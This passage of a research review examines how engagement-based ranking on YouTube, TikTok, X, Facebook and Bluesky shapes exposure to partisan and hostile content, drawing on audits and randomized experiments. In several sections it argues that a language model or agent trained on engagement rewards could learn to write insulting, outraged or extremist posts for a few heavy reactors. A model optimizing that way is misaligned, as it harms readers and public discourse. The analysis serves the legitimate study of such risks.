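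Whittaker (2022), in *Recommendation Systems and Extremism*, reports a similar balance. Some positive effect appeared in 10 of 15 studies, but many of the exceptions were among the newer ones. Studies that took more personal factors into account found weaker evidence against the algorithm.

### Bots that stop copying a person

A browsing record cannot show what the person would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose the histories of 125 users from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these users, 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 watched a lot of far-right material. For each user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the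 same information about all four.

One bot then went on copying the real person for 60 more videos. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule: take the top sidebar suggestion, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the viewer's preference as a difference:

preference = partisanship of the videos the person chose − partisanship of the videos the rule-following bot watched

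Under all three rules, the person ended up with more partisan videos than the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The reverse would have been expected if YouTube were pulling people toward extremes. On a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08, the estimated starting gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.047 for the homepage, and it widened with every far-right video in the person's earlier history. For centrist viewers, the bots and the person differed little.

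In a second experiment, bots watched videos from the history of a heavy far-right viewer, then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots that had watched 120, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

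This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommender moderates what heavy partisans watch, but it covers only desktop viewing after the 2019 changes, and the method attributes any difference between a viewer's history and a bot's to the viewer's preferences. Suppose that one in twenty suggestions is far-right and a viewer picks it every time. The viewer's history is then entirely far-right, a bot choosing at random has a history that is 5 percent far-right, and the formula attributes the whole difference to preference. That fairly describes who made the choice, but the viewer might have watched something else if YouTube had left out the far-right suggestion. The experiment compares a viewer's choices with choices made from the same suggestions without regard to content, so it cannot show what the viewer would watch if the suggestions were different.

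### TikTok, where there is less to choose

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another and gives viewers little control over what comes next, so their choices should explain less of what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited the feed with new sock puppet accounts every week from late April to November 2024. Some accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, and others watched none. All of them then spent six days watching what TikTok recommended. The 323 successful runs collected more than 280,000 recommendations.

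Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more material that favored their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more material from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The rate of videos attacking the account's own party was 14.2 percent for Democratic accounts and 5.8 percent for Republican ones.

The researchers built 48 models of a TikTok feed ranked by visible reactions such as likes, comments and plays, and none came close to producing so large a skew. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok also uses signals that outsiders cannot see, such as how long people watch. The training videos may have contributed too. Eight of the twelve Democratic sources were officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, and TikTok may have placed the two sets of accounts in different communities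 of viewers.

Both sides' accounts saw more attacks on opponents than praise for their own party. But an agent trained on comments would not necessarily learn to attack. Attack videos had more total views and likes than supportive videos, but per view they drew about as much engagement and fewer comments. The French audit found the opposite for toxic posts on Twitter. Whether a comment-based reward favors hostility may therefore depend on the platform and on whether "hostile" means insulting or merely critical.

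The share of political videos in an account's feed jumped after the training day and then declined, though it stayed well above the level for untrained accounts. Feeds became more partisan over the 27 weeks, but each week's accounts were new, so that reflects the campaign or changes at TikTok rather than a growing effect on any one viewer.

The study covers only English-language videos, a common limitation. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found them concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries and on English. The focus on English could matter for extremism in particular. Whittaker cites a study in which YouTube was more likely to recommend videos by Islamic State in Arabic than in English.

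### Language models as test accounts

Scripted sock puppets watch or scroll by a fixed rule. Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to control their accounts' behavior. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of American political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. The model read the text of each post and chose, in character, to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts browsed both feeds daily from November 5 to 28, 2024.

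Toxic posts were 39 percent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts that set groups against each other were 32 percent more common. Toxic posts made up 3.9 of every hundred posts in the chronological feed and about 5.4 in the ranked one. The increase in toxic posts was 80 percent for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones.

These accounts could not write replies, so the result cannot be explained by the cycle that Epstein and colleagues suspect, in which a user's own angry replies bring more provocation. X may have learned from other users that people who resemble these personas tend to reply to such posts, or it may have treated opening the replies as a sign of interest.

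Using a language model also let the researchers change only the age, gender or location that X could see, because every account with the same persona followed the same instructions. This would not be possible with real users. On average, these changes made little difference. Within particular personas, 26 of 252 estimated effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, but they pointed in different directions.

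The method's weak point is that GPT-4o may like or ignore posts in ways that a real conservative pensioner would not. The instructions also pushed it to interact at least once every five posts. Because every account was new, X had little information about it beyond this activity. The comparison between the two feeds is still sound for these accounts, but the difference may be larger or smaller for people.

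### How test settings change the answer

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) measured the effect of such choices by building a platform whose workings they knew. They trained a model to predict likes and retweets from the behavior of volunteers on Twitter, and used it to rank posts for 6,363 simulated users modeled on real French accounts. They could then run the same audit with different settings.

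An audit whose test users follow too few accounts would understate the difference in post age between the two feeds. When test users followed 10 to 100 accounts, the typical post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. When they followed a realistic number, it was 47 minutes old in the chronological feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked one. Reading too few posts would instead overstate the difference in author variety. The ranked feed had 40 percent less variety in its authors than the chronological feed in the top ten posts, but only 30 percent less over sessions of realistic length.

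Across all users, ranking favored right-wing legislators, much as Huszár and colleagues found in Twitter's own data. The political conclusion changed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics: ranking mostly favored legislators close to each user's views. Far-left users saw 42 percent more posts from Communist legislators and 31 percent fewer from the governing centrists. They also saw more from some far-right legislators, who shared their hostility to elites.

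Pooling users does not fully explain the rightward tilt on Twitter. The simulated platform predicts likes and retweets but not replies, and Epstein and colleagues found that people give likes and reposts mostly to posts that match their values. Morosini and colleagues separated their accounts by politics, and right-leaning posts were still 22 percent more common in the ranked feeds of left-leaning personas.

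### When supply can meet any demand

Demand explains most of the extreme viewing that researchers have recorded on YouTube after 2019, but earlier recommendations may have created some of that demand. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2020 may have found it through a recommendation in 2017, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the susceptible audience may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its recommendation system.

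*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) offers some evidence that slanted suggestions do not quickly create new demand. In one sitting, participants chose up to five videos from lists of four. In one version, three of the four shared the perspective of the video just watched, and in the other, two did. The difference had only limited effects on political attitudes, though one sitting is too short to detect a change that takes months. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) points out that supply is not fixed, since platforms' incentives also shape what creators produce.

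A language agent would remove most of the limits on the supply of extremist material. The people who watched extremist channels in 2020 had to find them, often by subscribing or by following links from other sites, and could watch only what someone had filmed. An agent could write continuously for each of them, in whatever tone held their attention. This could greatly increase what a very small group consumes without drawing in anyone new. The moderating effect that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found might also disappear. It presumably arose because most videos on YouTube are not extreme and because the company demoted borderline ones. The nearest equivalents for a trained model are the original model's behavior and the penalty for departing from it, and a developer can weaken that penalty.

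An agent that writes one post for everybody raises a different problem, because a small group that comments often can determine what everyone reads. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that by 2018 alt-right videos drew nearly one comment for every five views, more than any other group of channels they studied. Suppose a post has 1,000 readers, and a mild version gets comments from five of them. 980 readers do not want a harsher version, but eight of the other 20 comment on it. A reward based on the number of comments would score the harsher version higher. A chatbot that learned each reader's tastes separately would give that version only to the 20 who want it.

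If audience demand matters most, copies of one model trained on the same signal from different audiences should diverge, each toward what its audience already liked, and a copy trained on a broad audience should stay fairly moderate. If all the copies become more hostile, including those whose readers say they dislike hostility, the signal is the more likely cause.

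## Experiments that changed the ranking algorithm

To find out how a feed affects its readers, researchers have to change it for a randomly chosen group and leave it unchanged for the rest. These experiments test three claims: that engagement-based ranking changes what people see, that it changes what they think, and that a less divisive ranking would reduce engagement on the platform. The results support the first claim fairly consistently but look contradictory on the other two, partly because researchers made different changes to the feed.

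### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also reduced the uncivil language they saw and showed them more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. People spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, positions on issues or political knowledge.

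Facebook's ranking had apparently been limiting unreliable news while promoting incivility. Removing it would then have exposed people to more unreliable news and less incivility, and if both harden people's attitudes, the two changes could have cancelled out. The null result is for the combined effect of everything the algorithm did, so it doesn't show that incivility alone has no effect.

In a 2024 letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed its ranking during the study. The company introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. The original team replied that they had already warned in the paper that results might differ in another period or with another algorithm.

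Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because both groups were studied over the same weeks. But the objection weakens the finding that ranking reduces untrustworthy news, because that may have been true mainly under the emergency settings. The null result on attitudes also applies more narrowly, since the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered.

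Meta and its academic partners ran other experiments during the same election. These experiments limited reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

### Turning the ranking on at X

Guess and colleagues turned off the algorithm for people who had already been using it, many of them for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of turning it on. About a quarter of the people in their 2023 study were already using X's chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July, randomly assigned each to the chronological or algorithmic feed, and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

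| | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. About 3,760 people had started on the algorithm, three times as many as on the chronological feed, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected a reversal of the same size as the original shift.

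After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held much the same views as people who had used it all along. If the algorithm has most of its effect in the first weeks and the effect lasts, turning it off later would change little. However, this comparison was not randomized, because people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to be white, and more of them used X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not change the results.

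Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts afterward, versus 8.0 percent of those who did not. The researchers also found that if the switchers had gone back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left, so turning the algorithm off would not have restored the old feed.

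The evidence for this step is thin. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about 550 of the people who began on the chronological feed, so a gap of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. They also acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may want more control than most users and may react differently to the same posts. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly.

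Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether give the explanation some indirect support. Leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarization.

The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts in each feed, to see what the algorithm had promoted. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Amplification relative to the chronological feed was 1.17 for conservative posts and 1.03 for liberal ones. By source, it was 1.27 for political activists, 1.22 for entertainment accounts and 0.42 for news organizations. The researchers classified posts by politics and source but not by tone, so these figures don't show whether the activists' posts were angrier than the news they displaced.

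People changed their views on particular questions in the news, but neither switch changed how they felt about the parties (affective polarization) or which party they identified with. The shift in views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says that the result complements the Meta experiments rather than contradicting them. On this reading, X amplified whatever drew engagement, which at the time happened to be conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues leave open another possible cause, the preferences of the platform's owner. A language model trained on X's records would learn the conservative tilt if users' reactions produced it,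 but if the company had adjusted the ranking by hand, a model trained on reactions per view would learn much less of it.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes almost everything a person sees, including the amount of news, entertainment and material from strangers. Piccardi and colleagues argue in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) that this makes it a poor test of whether feeds polarize people. They proposed a narrower hypothesis, that feeds polarize people specifically by showing them polarizing content.

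In one experiment, researchers built a browser extension in which a language model read the posts in a user's X feed and moved those expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down, without deleting any. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part in the weeks after Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 race.

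According to Stray and colleagues, ten days of seeing fewer hostile posts reduced polarization by 2.1 points on a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100.

Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test on more platforms. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce hostility, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five algorithms, or none, to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people.

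Two of the algorithms only reordered posts. One raised posts that a classifier rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same and also lowered posts with insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, such as posts showing liberals who held a typically conservative view. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each person's interests.

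Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues compare with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades. Participants became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

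Two algorithms had significant effects individually. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, and raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. Raising constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but the results of the two reordering algorithms were too close to tell apart statistically, so they don't show that lowering toxic posts matters more than raising constructive ones.

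This evidence is modest because the polarization result, though it passed the 5 percent significance threshold, was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones. Participants therefore kept seeing much of their usual feed, which would make the measured effect smaller than if the platform itself had made the change.

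The other experiments could easily have missed effects this small. By a rough calculation from the p-value Gauthier and colleagues published, their estimate of how switching on the algorithm affected polarization and partisanship has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. Their experiment would not have detected an effect like the one Stray and colleagues measured. The experiments therefore do not clearly disagree on polarization. Changing the whole feed had no detectable effect, while reducing hostile posts or adding balanced material had a small one.

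A platform's choice of ranking could still have a larger effect than Stray and colleagues measured. They changed only the participants' feeds, so politicians and journalists had no new reason to write differently.

### An algorithm built for the experiment

Outside researchers can't fully inspect the algorithms on X and Facebook, which may change during a study. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets users install feeds made by outsiders, so Brady and colleagues built their own. They randomly assigned 2,000 existing Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

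The first feed was chronological. The second, based on engagement, took the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then selected those most similar to posts the participant had reacted to before. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", was also based on engagement but adjusted the ranking of political posts. It lowered those that a classifier rated toxic and raised those the classifier rated constructive. It also lowered political posts from anyone who posted more than five times in a day, a threshold that only the most active 1 percent of users exceed.

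The engagement-based feed contained more moral, emotional, toxic and political posts than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the largest increases, in moral outrage and political content, were about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase after the election at 57.3 percent. The diversified feed reduced most of this excess but did not remove it. Of the three feeds, the chronological one came closest to the mix of posts that people published on Bluesky.

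This Bluesky study is the clearest experimental evidence that ranking by engagement changes content, because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked. But their algorithm may not resemble those of the large platforms, which predict many kinds of reaction for each user. Another limitation is that Bluesky's users lean left.

In the experiment by Brady and colleagues, users of the engagement-based feed thought others found toxic political posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and so underestimated how tolerant the other participants were. They also overestimated how much their own side disliked the other side. The researchers had expected people who saw more toxic posts to conclude that others approved of such posts. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry responses, which readers may take as a sign of disapproval.

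Users of the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. Before the election, users of the engagement-based feed overestimated it by about 29 points, even though they saw more such posts. The engagement-based group was wrong about norms in one respect, but its estimate of toxic posts was slightly closer to the truth, so the experiment doesn't support a general claim that engagement-based ranking distorts people's picture of a platform.

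No feed made participants' positions on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues more or less extreme. According to one referee's summary in the study's published peer review file, users of the chronological feed felt less animosity themselves, but the researchers had listed this outcome as exploratory. They also replaced missing survey answers with the average for the participant's group, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

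### The price of a calmer feed

Guess and colleagues found that people used Facebook and Instagram much less with a chronological feed. On X, the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to it. But a chronological feed also removes much of what people find entertaining or interesting, so we can't tell from these differences how much engagement depends on hostility.

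Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) tested that more directly in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*. Their browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts, which means the toxic posts had been holding their attention. Participants' own posts also became less toxic.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in India that replaced a platform's personalized ranking with a random selection of posts. Users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall and less because they became less likely to share toxic material. A platform that counted only toxic shares might think it had changed people's behavior when many of them had lost interest.

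Stray and colleagues' algorithms reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized the time users spent, an outside change should not have increased it. The increase suggests that X could make its feed less divisive without losing users' attention. This depends on the new ranking, though, since the algorithm that replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties reduced time on X. The extension could not measure phone use, so some of these changes may reflect users switching devices.

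The two experiments' results may differ because Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues only removed posts. Stray and colleagues reordered the feed or added other content, which gave people another reason to stay. A toxic post can be more engaging than an average one and still be less engaging than a good replacement.

How people feel about a calmer feed also depends on how it is made calmer. According to Northwestern University, after the election, Bluesky users with the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more than users with the engagement-based feed did. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment reported slightly worse experiences overall. Most of that decline came from the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes, which both put unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. The algorithm that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, which most resembles the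 Bluesky one, caused no significant decline.

Brady and colleagues also found no difference in how often people logged in. This is weak evidence that platforms could adopt their design without people logging in less, because the instructions required participants to log in twice a day and to react or post at least three times a week. People who found their feed dull could not easily use it less without breaking the study's rules.

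The experiment that hid toxic posts has the most worrying implications for a language model trained on engagement. If a slightly insulting version of a post holds attention longer than a polite one, training will push the model toward insults, even if a different, friendlier post would have done just as well. The results from X suggest that penalizing toxicity might reduce engagement only a little, at least once the model had learned other ways to hold attention.

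### Whose reactions the signal records

Participants with the engagement-based feed on Bluesky saw more divisive posts. Brady and colleagues expected these participants to react to more of those posts, but found no increase. In one secondary analysis, toxic posts made up a smaller share of their engagement than of engagement by users of the chronological feed.

The main result is less precise than it sounds. Reactions to divisive posts were so rare that, for most kinds of content, the data could rule out only a fall of more than about 50 to 70 percent or a rise of more than about 100 to 175 percent, so a 50 percent increase would have gone undetected. The study did clearly show that hardly anyone in it reacted to such posts and that a few people accounted for much of the activity.

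Kellogg Insight explains how a feed can fill with outrage that most of its readers ignore. Small groups of users both write and react to most of the extreme material. The engagement-based feed drew its candidates from the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky, so those groups strongly influenced what everyone else saw. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people get more provocative posts because they reply angrily to them, but on Bluesky, other people's reactions seem to have been enough to bring such posts into a user's feed.

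A reward model could pick up the same bias from its training data. Suppose 20 people in a community of 1,000 each react to posts 50 times a week, and the other 980 each react once a week. The 20 supply 1,000 of the 1,980 weekly reactions. A developer who trains a reward model on all the reactions will give 2 percent of the community slightly more influence than everyone else combined, and a text generator trained on that model will write largely for them.

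The developer could give each person equal weight instead, which would reduce the group's influence to 2 percent. But the reward model would then be trained mostly on single reactions, which are weak evidence of what a person likes. Asking a random sample of people what they want to read would avoid this problem. A company that pools ratings from all its chatbot's users faces a similar choice if a few users do most of the rating.

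Although its formula rewarded constructive posts, the diversified feed in the live Bluesky experiment contained less constructive material than the engagement-based feed. A pilot with simulated feeds had the opposite result. Constructive posts made up 2.0 percent of the diversified feed, 0.9 percent of the engagement-based feed and 1.4 percent of all Bluesky posts.

When a referee asked why, Brady and colleagues found two causes. About a tenth of the posts the classifier rated constructive also expressed moral outrage, and the engagement-based feed promoted them for that outrage. For example, a post might make a careful case for investigating officials and then call their conduct disgusting. The most prolific accounts also wrote more than their share of both toxic and constructive posts, so ranking those accounts lower removed some of both.

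A developer who added a bonus for constructive writing to an engagement reward could run into the first problem. A well-argued post that harshly condemned someone would earn the bonus for its reasoning and engagement for its outrage, so a text generator could learn to write such posts.

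## How human writers and publishers responded to engagement rewards

People who write for a feed can see which of their posts do well, so they are the closest precedent for a language agent that learns from reactions. If a platform starts rewarding hostile posts, its feeds can become more hostile because the algorithm promotes hostile posts that people were already writing, because the same writers change what they write, or because new writers join to get the reward.

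Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts are hostile and that all posts get equal views. A new ranking then doubles the views of each hostile post, which raises the hostile share of views from 10 to 18 percent before anyone changes what they write. If the writers notice and make 15 of their 100 posts hostile, the share reaches 26 percent. If newcomers then add ten more hostile posts, it reaches 37 percent. Someone auditing only the feed could measure the total increase but not how much each cause contributed. Training a language model on reactions is most like existing writers changing what they write, so the most relevant evidence here is evidence that people changed their own writing.

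### Outrage that earned likes

William Brady, who later led the Bluesky experiment, looked for this change in people's Twitter histories. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2018. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger being forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane in 2017.

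The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets to recognize moral outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They tested whether getting more likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next. People tweet more of everything when they get more feedback, so the regression controlled for feedback on other tweets. It also controlled for how often each person tweeted and how much outrage they had expressed that week.

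When feedback on a user's outrage doubled, the model predicted 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. A lasting increase of that size would add about one outraged tweet a month for someone who writes ten a week. Feedback had a smaller effect on people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. The estimate may therefore understate how much people change when they first join.

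Brady and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning in people. In that theory, learning depends on the prediction error, or how far a reward differs from what the learner expected. The researchers estimated it as:

prediction error = yesterday's feedback on outrage − average feedback on outrage over the previous seven days

In both groups, better-than-expected feedback predicted more outrage. Worse-than-expected feedback predicted less outrage among the Kavanaugh users but had no reliable effect among the others. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more than their absence.

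Twitter histories cannot prove that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose to post either an outraged or a neutral ready-made tweet, trying to collect as many likes as possible.

In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes. Participants who had seen only neutral tweets began by favoring neutral ones, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10 percent a round. Participants whose feed had been three-quarters outrage chose outrage in the first round at odds of nearly five to one, and their odds then rose by only about 4 percent a round. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those slightly faster than others learned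 to post outrage. Participants learned to post whichever kind of tweet was rewarded, and outrage had no special advantage. But they were told to maximize likes using tweets someone else had written, so we can't infer from their choices what they would write under their own names.

Participants made their first-round choices before receiving any likes, so they must have picked up the style from the feed itself. People also wrote less toxic posts when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from them, which may have a similar explanation. On Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback. This complicates comparing a model before and after engagement training, because a model that had already learned to imitate an outraged community might change little when trained on that community's likes, even though its writing was hostile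 throughout.

### Which words earned clicks and shares

Upworthy, an American website that pioneered clickbait headlines, tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with about four headlines in each. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. The headlines in each trial led to the same story, so the difference cannot come from bad news being more interesting. But editors rewrote whole headlines instead of changing single words, so headlines with negative words may have differed in other ways too.

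Words associated with anger had no clear effect on clicks. Sad words raised them slightly, while fearful, joyful and moral words lowered them. An exploratory analysis did find more clicks for headlines that combined emotions into outrage or disapproval. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for private clicks. If so, agents should learn to write gloomy headlines when trained on clicks and angry ones when trained on shares.

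The trials measured what readers rewarded, not whether the editors became more negative in response. Positive words were slightly more common in the headlines than negative ones. The editors could hardly have learned from individual trials that negative words attract clicks. The average headline had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, so one negative word would have added about one click, while chance typically changes such a count by about seven. The pattern appears only when someone pools thousands of trials, as a developer does when training a reward model.

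In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as politicians' names or "leftist". Each such word raised the odds of a share by about 67 percent overall. The increase was 41 percent for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress. Words about the writer's own side had no significant effect overall.

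A post can mention the other side without being hostile. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. Posts that mentioned the other side did draw many more "angry" and "haha" reactions, which suggests that they were often hostile or mocking. But the link between mentions and shares is a correlation, and major news about a president would increase both. Rathje and colleagues also did not test whether politicians mentioned their opponents more after such posts did well.

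*Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on posts by pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources in Ukraine. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, out-group words were the strongest predictor of engagement in three of the four datasets, the exception being pro-Russian Twitter. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* gives a clearer counterexample, because positive words helped tweets about research papers spread but negative words did not.

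| Posts studied | Reaction measured | Each out-group word | Each negative word | Each positive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | Clicks | not measured | +2.3% | −1.0% |
| US news outlets and Congress | Shares | +67% | +14% | −5% |
| Ukrainian news sources before the invasion | All reactions | +4% to +23% | no effect to +5% | +2% to +5% |
| Pro-Ukrainian news sources after the invasion | All reactions | +6% to +7% | no effect | +3% to +7% |
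| Tweets about COVID-19 research | Retweets | not measured | no effect | +7.5% |

The studies used different word lists and models, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable, but the effect of positive words clearly changes direction with the setting. After Russia invaded Ukraine, posts expressing solidarity with Ukrainians were more strongly associated with engagement than posts expressing hostility to Russians. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports a similar change in the United States in July 2024, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Hostility usually predicted engagement best, but solidarity became more important immediately after a threat to a side's leader.

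Engagement rewards therefore do not always favor hostility. A reward model trained on ordinary political posts might keep scoring attacks highly after a crisis had made readers want solidarity, but an agent that kept learning from live reactions could adjust.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented case of publishers changing their posts to suit an algorithm began in January 2018, when Facebook altered its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, describes the point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. The points were then multiplied according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the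 same group or strangers.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would improve users' well-being by bringing friends and family closer. According to the documents, Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, though they spent less time there.

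That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

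Political parties described similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50 to 80 percent, according to an internal report by Facebook researchers from April 2019. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

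These accounts are more direct evidence that existing writers changed than any correlation between words and shares, because the writers named the algorithm as the reason. However, they are recollections without a comparison group, and BuzzFeed also had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect because the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence that began before the ranking changed.

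Facebook's data scientists thought the complaints were justified. They wrote in memos that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry voices more prominence, and that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. The memos concern reranking, which would have made feeds angrier even if BuzzFeed and the parties had not changed what they posted.

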